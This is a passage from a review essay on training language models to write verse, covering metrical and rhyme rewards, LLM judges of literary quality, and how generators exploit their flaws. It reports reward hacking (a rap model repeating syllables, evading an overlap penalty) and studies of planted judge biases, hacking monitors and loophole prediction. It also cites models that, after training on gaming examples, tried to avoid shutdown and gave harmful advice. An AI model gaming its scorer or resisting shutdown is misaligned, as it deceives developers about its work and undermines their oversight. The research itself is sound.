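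Each component runs from 0 to 1. Taking the maximum score across several versions of a rule is lenient, because a poem only has to fit one of them. A reward for English verse could combine the metrical systems of Shakespeare, Milton and Pope in the same way.

Qu and colleagues had three models write several poems for each prompt, then fine-tuned each model on its own highest-scoring poems. The gains were modest. The largest was for Qwen3-8B with one example in the prompt, which rose from 64.5 to 70.4 on a 100-point version of the score. When the prompt told it to state the rules before writing, its score fell by 3.1 points. This method can only select from what a model already writes, which limits the gain but also makes strange exploits less likely.

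Five native speakers rated poems by six models, none of which had gone through this training. Qwen3-32B had the highest form score of the four open-weight models, 68.6, but its overall quality rating was 2.50 out of 5. A smaller DeepSeek model scored 51.3 for form and 2.85 for quality. Qu and colleagues suggest that strict form may limit expression. The evidence for this is weak, since the speakers rated only five poems per model, and the two best models for form, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also the two best for quality.

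Models can learn metre very well by imitation alone. In *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Arabic model on about 109,000 classical poems, with prompts that named the metre, length and content. The model never received a score for its metre. The share of its poems in the requested metre, as measured by a separate classifier, rose from 26.5 to 95.2 per cent.

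Three of the researchers then rated 20 poems without knowing which system wrote them. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the original model for poetic quality (4.30 out of 5 against 3.30) but slightly lower for meaning (4.00 against 4.13). These scores show each system at its best, because Abbas and colleagues had first used language models to pick its five best poems. Over the wider test set, those language models gave the original model higher average marks than the fine-tuned model for meaning, fluency and coherence.

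This approach is a serious alternative to a metrical reward. The training gives the model no incentive to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and a model that imitates poets should also learn their departures from the metre, which a penalty score would remove. The main weakness of the approach is that it needs a large body of verse in the desired style.

### Reinforcement learning on rhyme and tone

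Early experiments with reinforcement learning used small networks. In *Generate and Revise*, Zugarini, Pasqualini and colleagues (2021) trained one network to choose which word of a draft quatrain to replace, while another supplied a word that fitted the context. The first network lost a point for each revision until the quatrain matched a given rhyme scheme, when it gained a point. It had no built-in rule that rhymes come at the ends of lines.

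When the network practised on the same ten drafts, its average reward rose from −10.2 to −1.2. With new drafts every time, which is the realistic test, it rose only from −14.8 to −12.4, equivalent to roughly two fewer revisions per poem. Zugarini and colleagues collected no human ratings because they considered the reward a direct measure of a revised poem's quality, which is true only if quality means matching the rhyme scheme.

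Song (2022), in *Composing Ci with Reinforced Non-autoregressive Text Generation*, trained a generator of *ci* poems with a reward that gave equal weight to correct line divisions, correct rhymes, variety of characters and variety of character pairs. The training still used real poems as examples. The rhyme score rose from 54.6 to 63.5 out of 100. Five readers familiar with Chinese poetry rated 50 poems on a three-point scale, and their average rating rose from 2.13 to 2.34, with gains in consistency, fluency, meaning and poetic quality.

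In this experiment, a reward for form came with better poems, but the rhyme reward probably contributed little to the improvement. When Song removed it and kept the other three rewards, the rhyme score was still 62.1, so the rhyme reward added little more than one point of the nearly nine gained. The two rewards for variety may better explain the readers' preference, since the system without reinforcement learning reused characters heavily. This remains a guess because Song gives human ratings only for all four rewards together.

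*Automatic Poetry Generation with Mutual Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Sun and colleagues, 2018) used a reward for Chinese quatrains based on statistical estimates of fluency, coherence, meaningfulness and overall quality, with no formal rules. Human ratings of overall quality rose from 2.58 to 3.60, compared with 3.97 for poems written by people.

The fluency reward used by Yi and colleagues is a useful template for metre. A language model gives very common phrases the highest probability, so the researchers gave full marks to any line whose probability was within half a standard deviation of the average for human verse, and lower marks to lines above or below that range. A metrical reward could similarly favour lines with penalties near Shakespeare's average of 4.1 rather than near 0, although it would then discourage both his smoothest and his roughest lines.

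A network can also learn to judge rhyme without a programmer writing the rule. In *Learning Rhyming Constraints using Structured Adversaries* (2019), one network learns to tell real poems from generated ones by comparing the words at the ends of their lines, and the generator learns to produce poems that this network classifies as real. Because the first network keeps learning during training, a trick that works early on may stop working later.

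*LyriCAR* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the group-comparison method from *DeepSeekMath* to translating English song lyrics into Chinese. The reward combined rule-based scores for line markers, length and rhyme with an LLM judge's score for translation quality. The rhyme score rose from 0.42 to 0.65 and the length score from 0.48 to 0.70. Training optimised these scores directly, so the gains do not rule out exploitation of the reward. More reassuringly, COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that was not part of the reward, rose from 77.4 to 81.1. Ren and colleagues used no human raters.

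The most direct test of a programmatic rhyme reward on a language model is *Constructing a Japanese Rap Lyric Generation Model with GRPO* (Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026), which trained a three-billion-parameter model to write two rhyming lines on a theme. Software works out the pronunciation of each line, keeps only the vowels and the syllable-final *n*, and compares the last five of these sounds. The reward penalises mismatches near the end of the line more heavily.

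Ogawa and Kawahara expected the model to use the same ending in both lines, so they subtracted points for any overlap in the last five written characters. The rhyme score and the overlap penalty each had a weight of four, and four simple checks on format and length each had a weight of one. Three regular listeners to Japanese rap used a five-point scale to rate lyrics the model wrote for 100 themes before and after reinforcement learning.

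| Rating | Mean before | Mean after | Share at 3 or above, before | Share at 3 or above, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of rhyme | 2.39 | 2.38 | 23% | 27% |
| Lack of repetition | 2.96 | 3.07 | 47% | 64% |
| Unpredictability of rhyme | 2.08 | 2.18 | 9% | 22% |

More lyrics reached a decent standard, but the averages hardly moved because the number of very bad ones also grew. Collapsed outputs, which had broken formatting, invalid Japanese, stray Latin letters or meaningless repetition, rose from two in 100 before training to 17 after. The low penalty for drift may have contributed. It was 0.001, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 in the lyric translation experiment, so it did little to keep the model close to normal Japanese.

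### Exploits in the published output

Repetition is the clearest exploit. At higher learning rates, the total reward for Japanese rap sometimes rose for a while, but the model began to repeat syllables regardless of the theme. For the theme "burn", its second line was "Kogetokutokutokutokutoku", a word for scorching followed by *toku* five times.

The reward function helps explain this. Both lines of the pair have twelve vowels and end in the same five, *u-o-u-o-u*. If the software pronounces the Latin letters as intended, the pair gets full marks for format, length and rhyme. The overlap penalty takes off only 1.33 points, because the two endings share two of their six different letters. The total is 6.67 out of 8.

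Ogawa and Kawahara selected the final model using both reward and checks of its output for broken formatting and lack of variety. They chose an early version from the run with the lowest learning rate. This version still wrote the 17 collapsed outputs. Some of these failures are better explained by unstable training than by exploitation of the reward, because an output with broken formatting loses reward.

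One corrupted pair looks more like evasion of the penalty. For the theme "strained back", the first line ends in the Japanese word *jōtai*, "state", and the second ends in a nonsensical phrase with the Latin letters "tai" attached. The sound repeats, but the last five characters of the two lines have none in common, so the pair gets a rhyme score of 0.938 and no overlap penalty. Reinforcement learning could produce such a pair without any planning by the model, because it strengthens whatever happens to score well.

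Zugarini and colleagues print quatrains that show both filler and loss of sense, although they do not describe these as faults. One draft has four lines of eight syllables. To make the last three lines rhyme, the system changed "the wintry sky" to "the wintry night away" and added "today" to the end of the last line. Both lines now have ten syllables, which breaks the metre, but the reward did not measure metre. In another quatrain, "sweat and ache with toil" became "sweat and chill with toil" to rhyme with "ill". The new phrase is grammatical but nearly contradicts itself.

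It is easier to document a checker's errors than to show that a generator exploited them. The rhyme component in *Deep-speare* gave *blood* and *stood* a similarity of 1.000 and *rove* and *love* 0.999, above the 0.9 it required for a rhyme. It gave *sky* and *high* only 0.164 and *endeavour* and *never* 0.028. The component had learned from spelling, so it missed many rhymes whose endings are spelled differently. These pairs come from test sonnets and do not show how often the generator benefited from the mistakes.

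Some of the apparent errors are also disputed. Older poets rhymed words like *rove* and *love*, and Lau and colleagues trained the component on sonnets partly because a modern dictionary may not reflect older rhymes. The dictionary they used for checking also fails to count *sire* and *ire* as a rhyme.

### Exploits that are only predictions

Researchers expect identical rhyme more often than any other exploit, but the published experiments contain little direct evidence of it. Ogawa and Kawahara penalized it in advance. Song describes a poem that rhymes two characters with the same pronunciation, which Chinese poets normally avoid, but the system without reinforcement learning produced that poem, so the reward did not cause the fault.

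A model could avoid the penalty for Japanese rap by spelling the same word in two scripts. It could end one line with 美学 (*bigaku*, "aesthetics") and the other with びがく, the same word spelled phonetically. The two spellings sound identical but share no characters. Comparing pronunciations as well as characters would prevent this, but it would also penalize some good rhymes.

Traditions differ on whether a repeated sound is a fault. The Greek program counts *krínoi*, "lilies", and *krínei*, "judges", as a pure rhyme, although they sound exactly alike. A Greek generator could therefore rely on homophones without breaking any rule, but a Chinese generator that did so would annoy its readers.

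The *ci* score in *PoeTone* has larger gaps. It doesn't check meaning or repetition, so if a pattern's rhymes all have the same tone, a generator can get a perfect score with just two characters, using one wherever the pattern requires a level tone and the other wherever it requires an oblique one. The best average of any model in the benchmark was 82.4.

Even a badly malformed poem can do well, because the tone component ignores lines of the wrong length. Suppose that one line of an eight-line pattern has the right length and perfect tones, and that every line ends in the same character. The score is

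$$0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65,$$

or 65 out of 100. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9 after fine-tuning when its prompt contained no example. The model probably never wrote such a poem, so selecting its best attempts could not reinforce one. Reinforcement learning would have more chance of finding the loophole, since it can build up a partial version over many steps.

The tone check could also reward the wrong pronunciation. It uses modern Mandarin, in which some characters have moved from the oblique class to the level class since the Song dynasty. A line that a Song poet would have considered correct can therefore lose points, and a generator would learn to avoid those characters. Ogawa and Kawahara mention a similar limitation, that their software may misread Japanese characters with several readings, but they do not report a generator exploiting it.

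In *LyriCAR*, the rhyme score averages the similarity of neighbouring line endings, so identical endings should get the maximum. The LLM judge is meant to ensure that translations preserve the meaning, but to save computation it evaluates only candidates that score between 0.5 and 0.7. If those scores come from the formal rules, the judge would never evaluate a nonsensical translation with excellent rhyme and length.

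The English loopholes are also still predictions, because no published training run appears to have used a reward that would favour strings of "the cup" or *did*, or commas added to make a misplaced stress permissible. The Japanese experiment makes the first two more plausible, because its model found a repeated string of syllables that satisfied a rule about sound.

### From gamed poems to other behaviour

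A nonsensical couplet is harmless, but a model that learns to game one score may also game others. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the stated grading method on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on these examples.

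The models went on to game tasks that were not in the training data. When they could choose a grader, they preferred a less knowledgeable one, and when they had to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high reward. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. In some answers, it described plans for a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband or tried to avoid being shut down.

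Taylor and colleagues' models copied finished examples of gaming, which is the main reason for caution. The Japanese rap model instead found high-scoring syllables by trial and error, and nothing in its training data presented this as a way to cheat a grader. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say it needs confirming with more realistic tasks and training methods. A verse generator trained on a metrical rule would be a simple way to do this, because its exploits are easy to count. So far, researchers who have trained models on rules of verse have tested them only on verse.

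## Experiments that use language models as judges of literary quality

Rules of verse form ignore meaning, so a rap lyric that repeated *toku* five times could earn 6.67 points out of 8. Many developers use language models to score writing because these models can take meaning into account. A reward model is a language model that developers train to score texts using people's choices between other texts. An LLM judge is usually a general-purpose model prompted to grade a text, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria).

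Either kind of scorer can penalise nonsense, cliché or a strained image that no metrical rule would catch, but its mistakes are harder to find. Klein could work out from Halle and Keyser's definition that their rule accepts ten stressed syllables in a row. Nobody can do this with a language model, so developers have to find its mistakes by testing.

### Agreement with readers

A common way to train a reward model is the Bradley–Terry method. The model gives every text a score $r$, and the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a reader will prefer text A to text B:

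$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A text that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen over it, and a text that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the texts people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, applied this method to short stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a shared prompt and vote on the results. They collected 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. Because earlier stories have more time to collect votes, they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. The more popular story was the longer one in 65 per cent of pairs, so they discarded pairs until length no longer predicted popularity. A small reward model trained without this correction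 for length strongly favoured longer stories.

The best trained models picked the more popular story in 78 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of ten general-purpose judges, with 73 per cent, and the two weakest scored below 60. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

Reddit votes are a particular kind of literary judgement. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke, while many of the losers were dry or confusing. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

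A second test used new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two. They preferred the story ranked best 57 per cent of the time and the one ranked worst 41 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories. Picking the best of 64 is a mild form of optimization, so the result is encouraging for the reward model, but a 16-point lead is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. Differences in taste among the workers probably explain part of why the lead was so small.

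For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations for training and 500 for testing. Their reward model, which writes an analysis of both continuations before choosing one, agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3 per cent of the test pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed on 62 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60 per cent. Koziev's score for metre and rhyme agreed with experts on roughly 59 per cent of closely matched Russian poems. The texts and experts were different, but general-purpose models may not be much better judges than a simple formal score when the candidates are close in quality.

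The two studies had conflicting results on whether a reward model should reason before it answers. In *LitBench*, reasoning lowered accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, and Bradley–Terry models were among the best. Li and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model reached only 54.1 per cent. A likely reason for the conflict is that the reasoning model in *LitBench* was trained only to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues also started with imitation, which gave 63.1 per cent, but then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, which added 5.2 points.

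### Training on a judge's verdicts

Li and colleagues then used their reward model to train a story generator with 72 billion parameters. The reward model can only compare two stories, so for each prompt the program picked one of the generator's outputs at random as a reference. Every other output earned +1 if the reward model ranked it above the reference and −1 if not.

Human annotators compared stories written for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained generator to its earlier version in 72.4 per cent of comparisons and the earlier version in 17.5 per cent, and the rest were ties. The trained generator won 59.1 per cent of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 25.4 per cent. It also won 62.7 per cent of comparisons with a generator trained in the same way on the weaker Bradley–Terry reward. This is the best evidence that a learned reward can improve creative writing, because people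 confirmed the improvement and the more accurate reward produced better stories.

A reward model that disagrees with experts on almost a third of pairs can still be very useful if its errors are random, because they largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons and training still moves in the right direction. If the errors consistently favour the same feature, training makes that feature more common.

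In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM judge with a reward model on Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. To improve the judge's prompt, they had one model write bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, while another analysed the judge's mistakes and suggested changes. The final judge either accepts or rejects a greeting.

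The reward model learned from pairs of greetings that a group of language models had selected through debate. An advocate argued for a greeting, a critic argued against it, a third model decided, and a fourth reviewed the decision. Without the critic, the group accepted every greeting, and without the advocate it rejected 93 per cent of the good ones.

Trained evaluators, who were employees and graduate-level interns, all Chinese and living in China, then rated the greetings. The rubric gave language quality and creativity 30 per cent each, emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness 15 per cent each, and richness of content 10 per cent. Evaluators scored each criterion from 1 to 3, and a greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2.

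| System | Passed, common occasions | Passed, other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the LLM judge | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is superior, but it leads by only 0.4 and 1.2 points in human ratings. Convenience is a better argument for the judge, because it worked without fine-tuning the generator first, whereas training with the reward model alone did not converge. Fine-tuning on examples alone produced most of the improvement. A pass mark also doesn't measure whether the greetings became better than acceptable, or more alike.

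The judge was more lenient than the debating models. Wei and colleagues tested both systems on 1,000 popular greetings and 1,000 unpopular ones, with popularity measured by clicks and copying. The published precision and recall imply that the judge accepted about 27 per cent of the unpopular greetings, compared with 13 per cent for the debating models. Yet training on the judge's verdicts gave results at least as good as training on the debating models' verdicts. The rate at which a scorer accepts existing bad texts is therefore a poor guide to what happens in training, where the generator supplies the texts.

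### Systematic errors in literary judgement

Some LLM judges can hardly distinguish between machine-written stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge gave every such story a perfect score for originality, creativity, value and three other qualities, in sharp contrast to human evaluators. Neither the judge nor the human evaluators knew who had written the stories. A generator rewarded with this judge's scores for those qualities would learn nothing, because the scores are identical. The same happens with the toy metrical reward when all the lines in a group score 0.

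Judges also respond to information outside the text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) tested how labels naming a human or an AI author affected judgements of literary style. The labels shifted the preferences of 13 language models by 34.3 percentage points and those of 556 people by 13.7 points. A generator could conceivably exploit this by signing its poems with a human name.

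Famous texts make poor tests of a judge because a model that praises Shakespeare's sonnets may only be recognising them. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of the theories of literary quality implicit in models' reasoning, found that a model recognised where passages came from, and warns that familiarity or authority may have influenced its verdicts. A judge's stated reasons do not settle whether recognition influenced it, because language models can give plausible explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer.

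*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) compared human and model ratings of sentences that sound deep but mean little. On a five-point scale, people gave these sentences an average of 2.56 for profundity, and language models gave them 3.70. The models are old, and prompts with worked examples brought GPT-4's ratings close to the human ones. The models also ranked the different kinds of statement in the same order as people, and a GPT model overrated mundane and motivational statements about as much as pseudo-profound ones. Such a uniform bias is less worrying for training than a judge that puts bad texts above good ones, because an amount added equally to every score disappears when training subtracts the group's average.

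Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found an error of this more harmful kind in 2026. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, Heilig started with a plain text in which a man walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, then made it more and more far-fetched by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. Heilig had OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate the literary quality of each version out of 10, and repeated the tests many times.

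The models consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain text, even with reasoning turned on. They gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument also changed the models' rating of it, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that this could bypass a model's judgement, but doubted that people are so different from models. He has a point, since readers do sometimes admire prose because it is obscure. But the people in the 2023 study rated pseudo-profound sentences below the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that they were harder to impress.

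The Star's report of Heilig's result gives no scores or number of runs, so the size of the effect is unclear. The plain text is also deliberately flat, and a reader might reasonably give it a low mark for literary quality. The more serious finding is that the models rated near-gibberish highly. OpenAI has since released newer models, and it may have reacted to this line of research even earlier. After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If so, repeating the same test would overstate how much the judge had improved.

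In 2025, Heilig also read GPT-5's fiction and argued that OpenAI had optimized the model to write what other language models rate highly, and that its writing made less sense to people as a result. The later tests are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because a model could learn the same preferences from the texts it imitates.

The result matters for verse because an LLM judge is the obvious way to stop a metrical reward from producing meaningless lines. The invented line "The marrow of the cipher bleeds the dawn" has no stress in a weak position, so the toy reward gives it the maximum score. A judge with the preferences Heilig describes might do the same. Adding this judge would eliminate lines like "the cup the cup", but could replace them with meaningless lines in grander language.

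### Planting a known bias

When a judge's scores rise during training, the writing may be improving or the generator may be exploiting a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by writing the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises while the average true quality stays level or falls. Averaging several judges reduces the noise but does not remove any bias they share.

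In an ordinary training run, researchers can see only $J$. Wang and colleagues therefore built a judge with a known bias. One language model scored each output against the rubric, and a second checked for a chosen feature. If the feature was present, the output received a 0.5 bonus. They trained the generator on the total but recorded the two parts separately.

Wang and colleagues tried four biases, which favoured particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. A four-billion-parameter model generated the responses for two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of bias and task. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two, the generator produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

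They identified the start of hacking as the first training step at which both the gap between the total and the unbiased score and the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common step.

Hacking started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good outputs. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful outputs than in unsuccessful ones.

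| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, a higher ratio goes with an earlier start, probably because training for quality makes a feature with a high ratio more common even before the bonus has much effect. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

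If the same is true of literary judges, a bias toward striking images would be more dangerous than a bias toward self-praise. Striking images are common in good poems, so a generator would start using more of them early in training, and the judge would keep rewarding them after they stopped making sense. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not train on poems or stories.

The hacked models also became worse at their tasks. On the health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, and training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On a separate writing benchmark, the same three models scored 4.5, 4.1 and 3.3. But some hacked models still scored well on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where another language model picks the better of two answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this evaluator was biased towards the same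 patterns, in which case a second LLM judge would be a poor check on the first.

Finally, they built a language-model agent to detect hacking from the training records alone. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the unbiased scores or the planted bias. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, identified a feature the generator might be exploiting, measured how common that feature was over time, and narrowed down the step at which its frequency began to rise sharply.

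The best version of the monitor came within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, which makes sense because a single self-satisfied answer looks harmless and only the trend is suspicious. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it does not measure false alarms.

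The experiment's weakness is that it uses another language model's score as its measure of true quality. That score is good enough to detect a bias the researchers planted themselves. But if the supposedly unbiased judge also favoured ornate nonsense, the experiment could not detect that bias, because it would count the nonsense as quality.

### Which flaw a generator exploits first

A judge can have many flaws, and a developer would like to know which ones matter before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple calculation. Training can reinforce a bad kind of answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. The expected number of rewarded bad answers of one kind per training step, which they call its exposure, is

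$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers the model generates per step, $p$ is the share of answers that are of this kind, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. They predicted that the model would first exploit the kind with the highest exposure.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that can fool LLM judges, such as empty formatting and phrases that merely introduce a solution. Their task was mathematics, where a program could check every answer against the known solution. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and they used the program only to identify the judge's errors.

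The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Lyu and colleagues trained wrote such worthless answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. They therefore mixed such answers into a short fine-tuning stage, with each kind making up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. They varied the amounts independently of how readily the judges accepted each kind. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured both quantities and recorded their predictions.

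The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of exploit to appear had the highest exposure, which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The first exploit was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the kind the model produced most often in only two. In five runs, it was neither.

Six further runs tested the calculation more directly, with only two kinds of worthless answer in each. The kind with the higher exposure won every time. In four runs, the judge was less likely to accept the winner than its rival, but the model produced the winner 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. In the other two, the model produced the winner only about three quarters as often as its rival, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

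Acceptance alone was almost as good as exposure at predicting whether the model would exploit a given kind of answer at all, but exposure was better at predicting which exploit would come first. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. Of two closely related judges, the one with 97.9 per cent accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3 per cent in only one of three.

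Exposure also predicted when exploitation would increase sharply. In the main runs, this happened after the model had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the same kind of worthless answer, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The calculation does not predict what happens afterwards. In three of the runs with two kinds of answer, the second kind later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often.

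All the exploitation occurred on hard problems because scores were normalised within the group of eight answers the model wrote to each problem. An accepted answer's normalised score is about 2.5 if the judge accepts no others in the group, but only about 0.35 if the judge accepts seven of the eight. On a problem the model can rarely solve, a worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

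The main reason for caution is that the researchers planted the exploits. The three control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment is good evidence of which of several available exploits a model will adopt first, but it provides little evidence of how often a model will find one without help.

### Exposure under a metrical rule

Nobody has tested the exposure calculation on verse, so what follows is an inference from the mathematics results. For a metrical rule, $p$ would be the share of the generator's lines with a particular fault, and $a$ would be the share of those faulty lines that pass the rule.

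Suppose a generator writes 256 lines per step. It pads one line in 20 with an empty word such as "away", and 60 per cent of the padded lines scan. Padding then has an exposure of $256 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 \approx 7.7$ rewarded lines per step. "The cup the cup the cup the cup the cup" always passes, but if the generator writes such a line once in a million attempts, its exposure is about 0.0003, or one rewarded line every 3,900 steps. These rates are invented, but the two exposures differ by a factor of about 30,000, so even large errors in the rates would not change the order. A developer should expect padding long before this kind of repetition. The quatrains that Zugarini and colleagues printed are consistent with this, since their system added "away" and "today" to reach its rhymes.

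Metrists invent lines as counterexamples to each other's theories, but these lines show only what a rule accepts, not how often a language model would write something similar. For example, "As gazelles leap a never-resting brook" shows that the Shakespeare grammar can accept a misplaced word stress. To estimate how often such faults would occur, a developer could sample several thousand lines from the generator before training, score them with the rule, and ask readers to mark the high-scoring lines they consider bad. The developer could then fix the most common faults first. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples, about 5 per cent of what their model wrote in one training run, to measure how often it produced each kind of answer.

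Fixing one fault would probably lead the model to exploit another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one kind of worthless answer and predicted which kind the model would exploit instead, and they were right in three of them.

The result for hard problems suggests that unfamiliar metres are riskier than iambic pentameter. When most of a generator's lines already scan, a bad line that passes gets little more reward than the others in its group. If the generator has barely learned the metre, that line may be the only one to pass, and it would then get more reward than all the others.

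The calculation is less reliable for a graded score such as the maxent penalty. The judges in the mathematics experiment either accepted or rejected an answer, and the worthless answers were complete from the start. A graded score can reward a line that is slightly more repetitive than its neighbours if the repetition makes it smoother. Training could then reach "the cup the cup" through small improvements, even though the starting model almost never writes that line.

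## Observations of the verse that released models write

Developers tune chat models on people's approval of their answers, and no developer is known to have included a metrical rule in the reward. The models still write verse that is more regular than that of most human poets, at least in the English tests published so far.

### Rhyme

In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) collected 15,018 poems from nine models. Some of the 22 prompts asked for rhymed verse, some asked for unrhymed verse, and some left the choice open. Heuser used pronunciations from Prosodic and counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40 per cent of its lines had an exact rhyme. Heuser then checked this method against poems that editors had labelled by hand. Of the poems it classed as rhymed, 88 per cent were rhymed, and it identified 90 per cent of all the rhymed poems. For the human comparison, Heuser used 1,000 poems per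 half-century by poets born between 1600 and 2000.

| Poems | Share that rhyme |
|---|---|
| Human, before the late nineteenth century | 84–91% |
| Human, late nineteenth century | 70% |
| Human, early twentieth century | 14% |
| Human, postwar poets | 4% |
| Models, choice left open | 95% |
| Models, asked for unrhymed verse | 53% |

When the prompt left the choice open, every model rhymed 93 to 99 per cent of the time. Two of the six open prompts asked for four-line stanzas or groups of two lines, which may hint at rhyme. But even if those two always produced rhyme, the other four must have produced it at least about nine times in ten, assuming Heuser used each prompt equally often.

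The models differed much more when asked for unrhymed verse. Gemini Pro rhymed 88 per cent of the time and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 83 per cent. The Claude models rhymed 50 per cent of the time, the ChatGPT models 36 per cent, DeepSeek 31 per cent and Llama 25 per cent. Some of this rhyming may come from misinterpreted terms, since three of the eight prompts asked for free verse, blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman without mentioning rhyme. Blank verse is unrhymed iambic pentameter, but only the ChatGPT models left it unrhymed.

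In a second experiment, Heuser gave models the first five lines of real poems, asked them to write the rest, and discarded completions that reproduced the original. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3.1. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow requests and satisfy users. When they continued postwar poems, the base version rhymed about 10 per cent of the time and the tuned version about 60 per cent.

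This comparison is the best evidence that tuning causes the excess of rhyme, because both versions had the same original training and the base version comes close to the poets' 4 per cent. But it covers only one pair of models. Instruction tuning also usually combines imitation of example answers with training on people's preferences, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Rhyming seems to be a default that a prompt can partly override, since Llama rhymed much less when asked for unrhymed verse.

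Another possible explanation is that the training data contained too many rhymed poems. OLMo 2's data is public, so Heuser searched it for lines from literary poems. For closed models, Heuser tested whether they could recite a poem from memory. In three of the four comparisons, the poems found or recited did not differ significantly in rhyme from the rest, and in the fourth the difference was tiny.

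These searches covered only published literary poems. *Do LLMs normalise or idealise*, a 2026 blog post by Jill Walker Rettberg about a reading group's discussion of Heuser's work, reports the fan fiction scholar Marianne Gunderson's objection that the web contains masses of amateur poetry, which may rhyme far more than literary verse. The base version of Llama had the same data and rarely rhymed, which is some evidence against this objection. However, five unrhymed lines by a published poet are a much stronger clue to what should follow than a bare request for "a poem".

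### Stress in iambic lines

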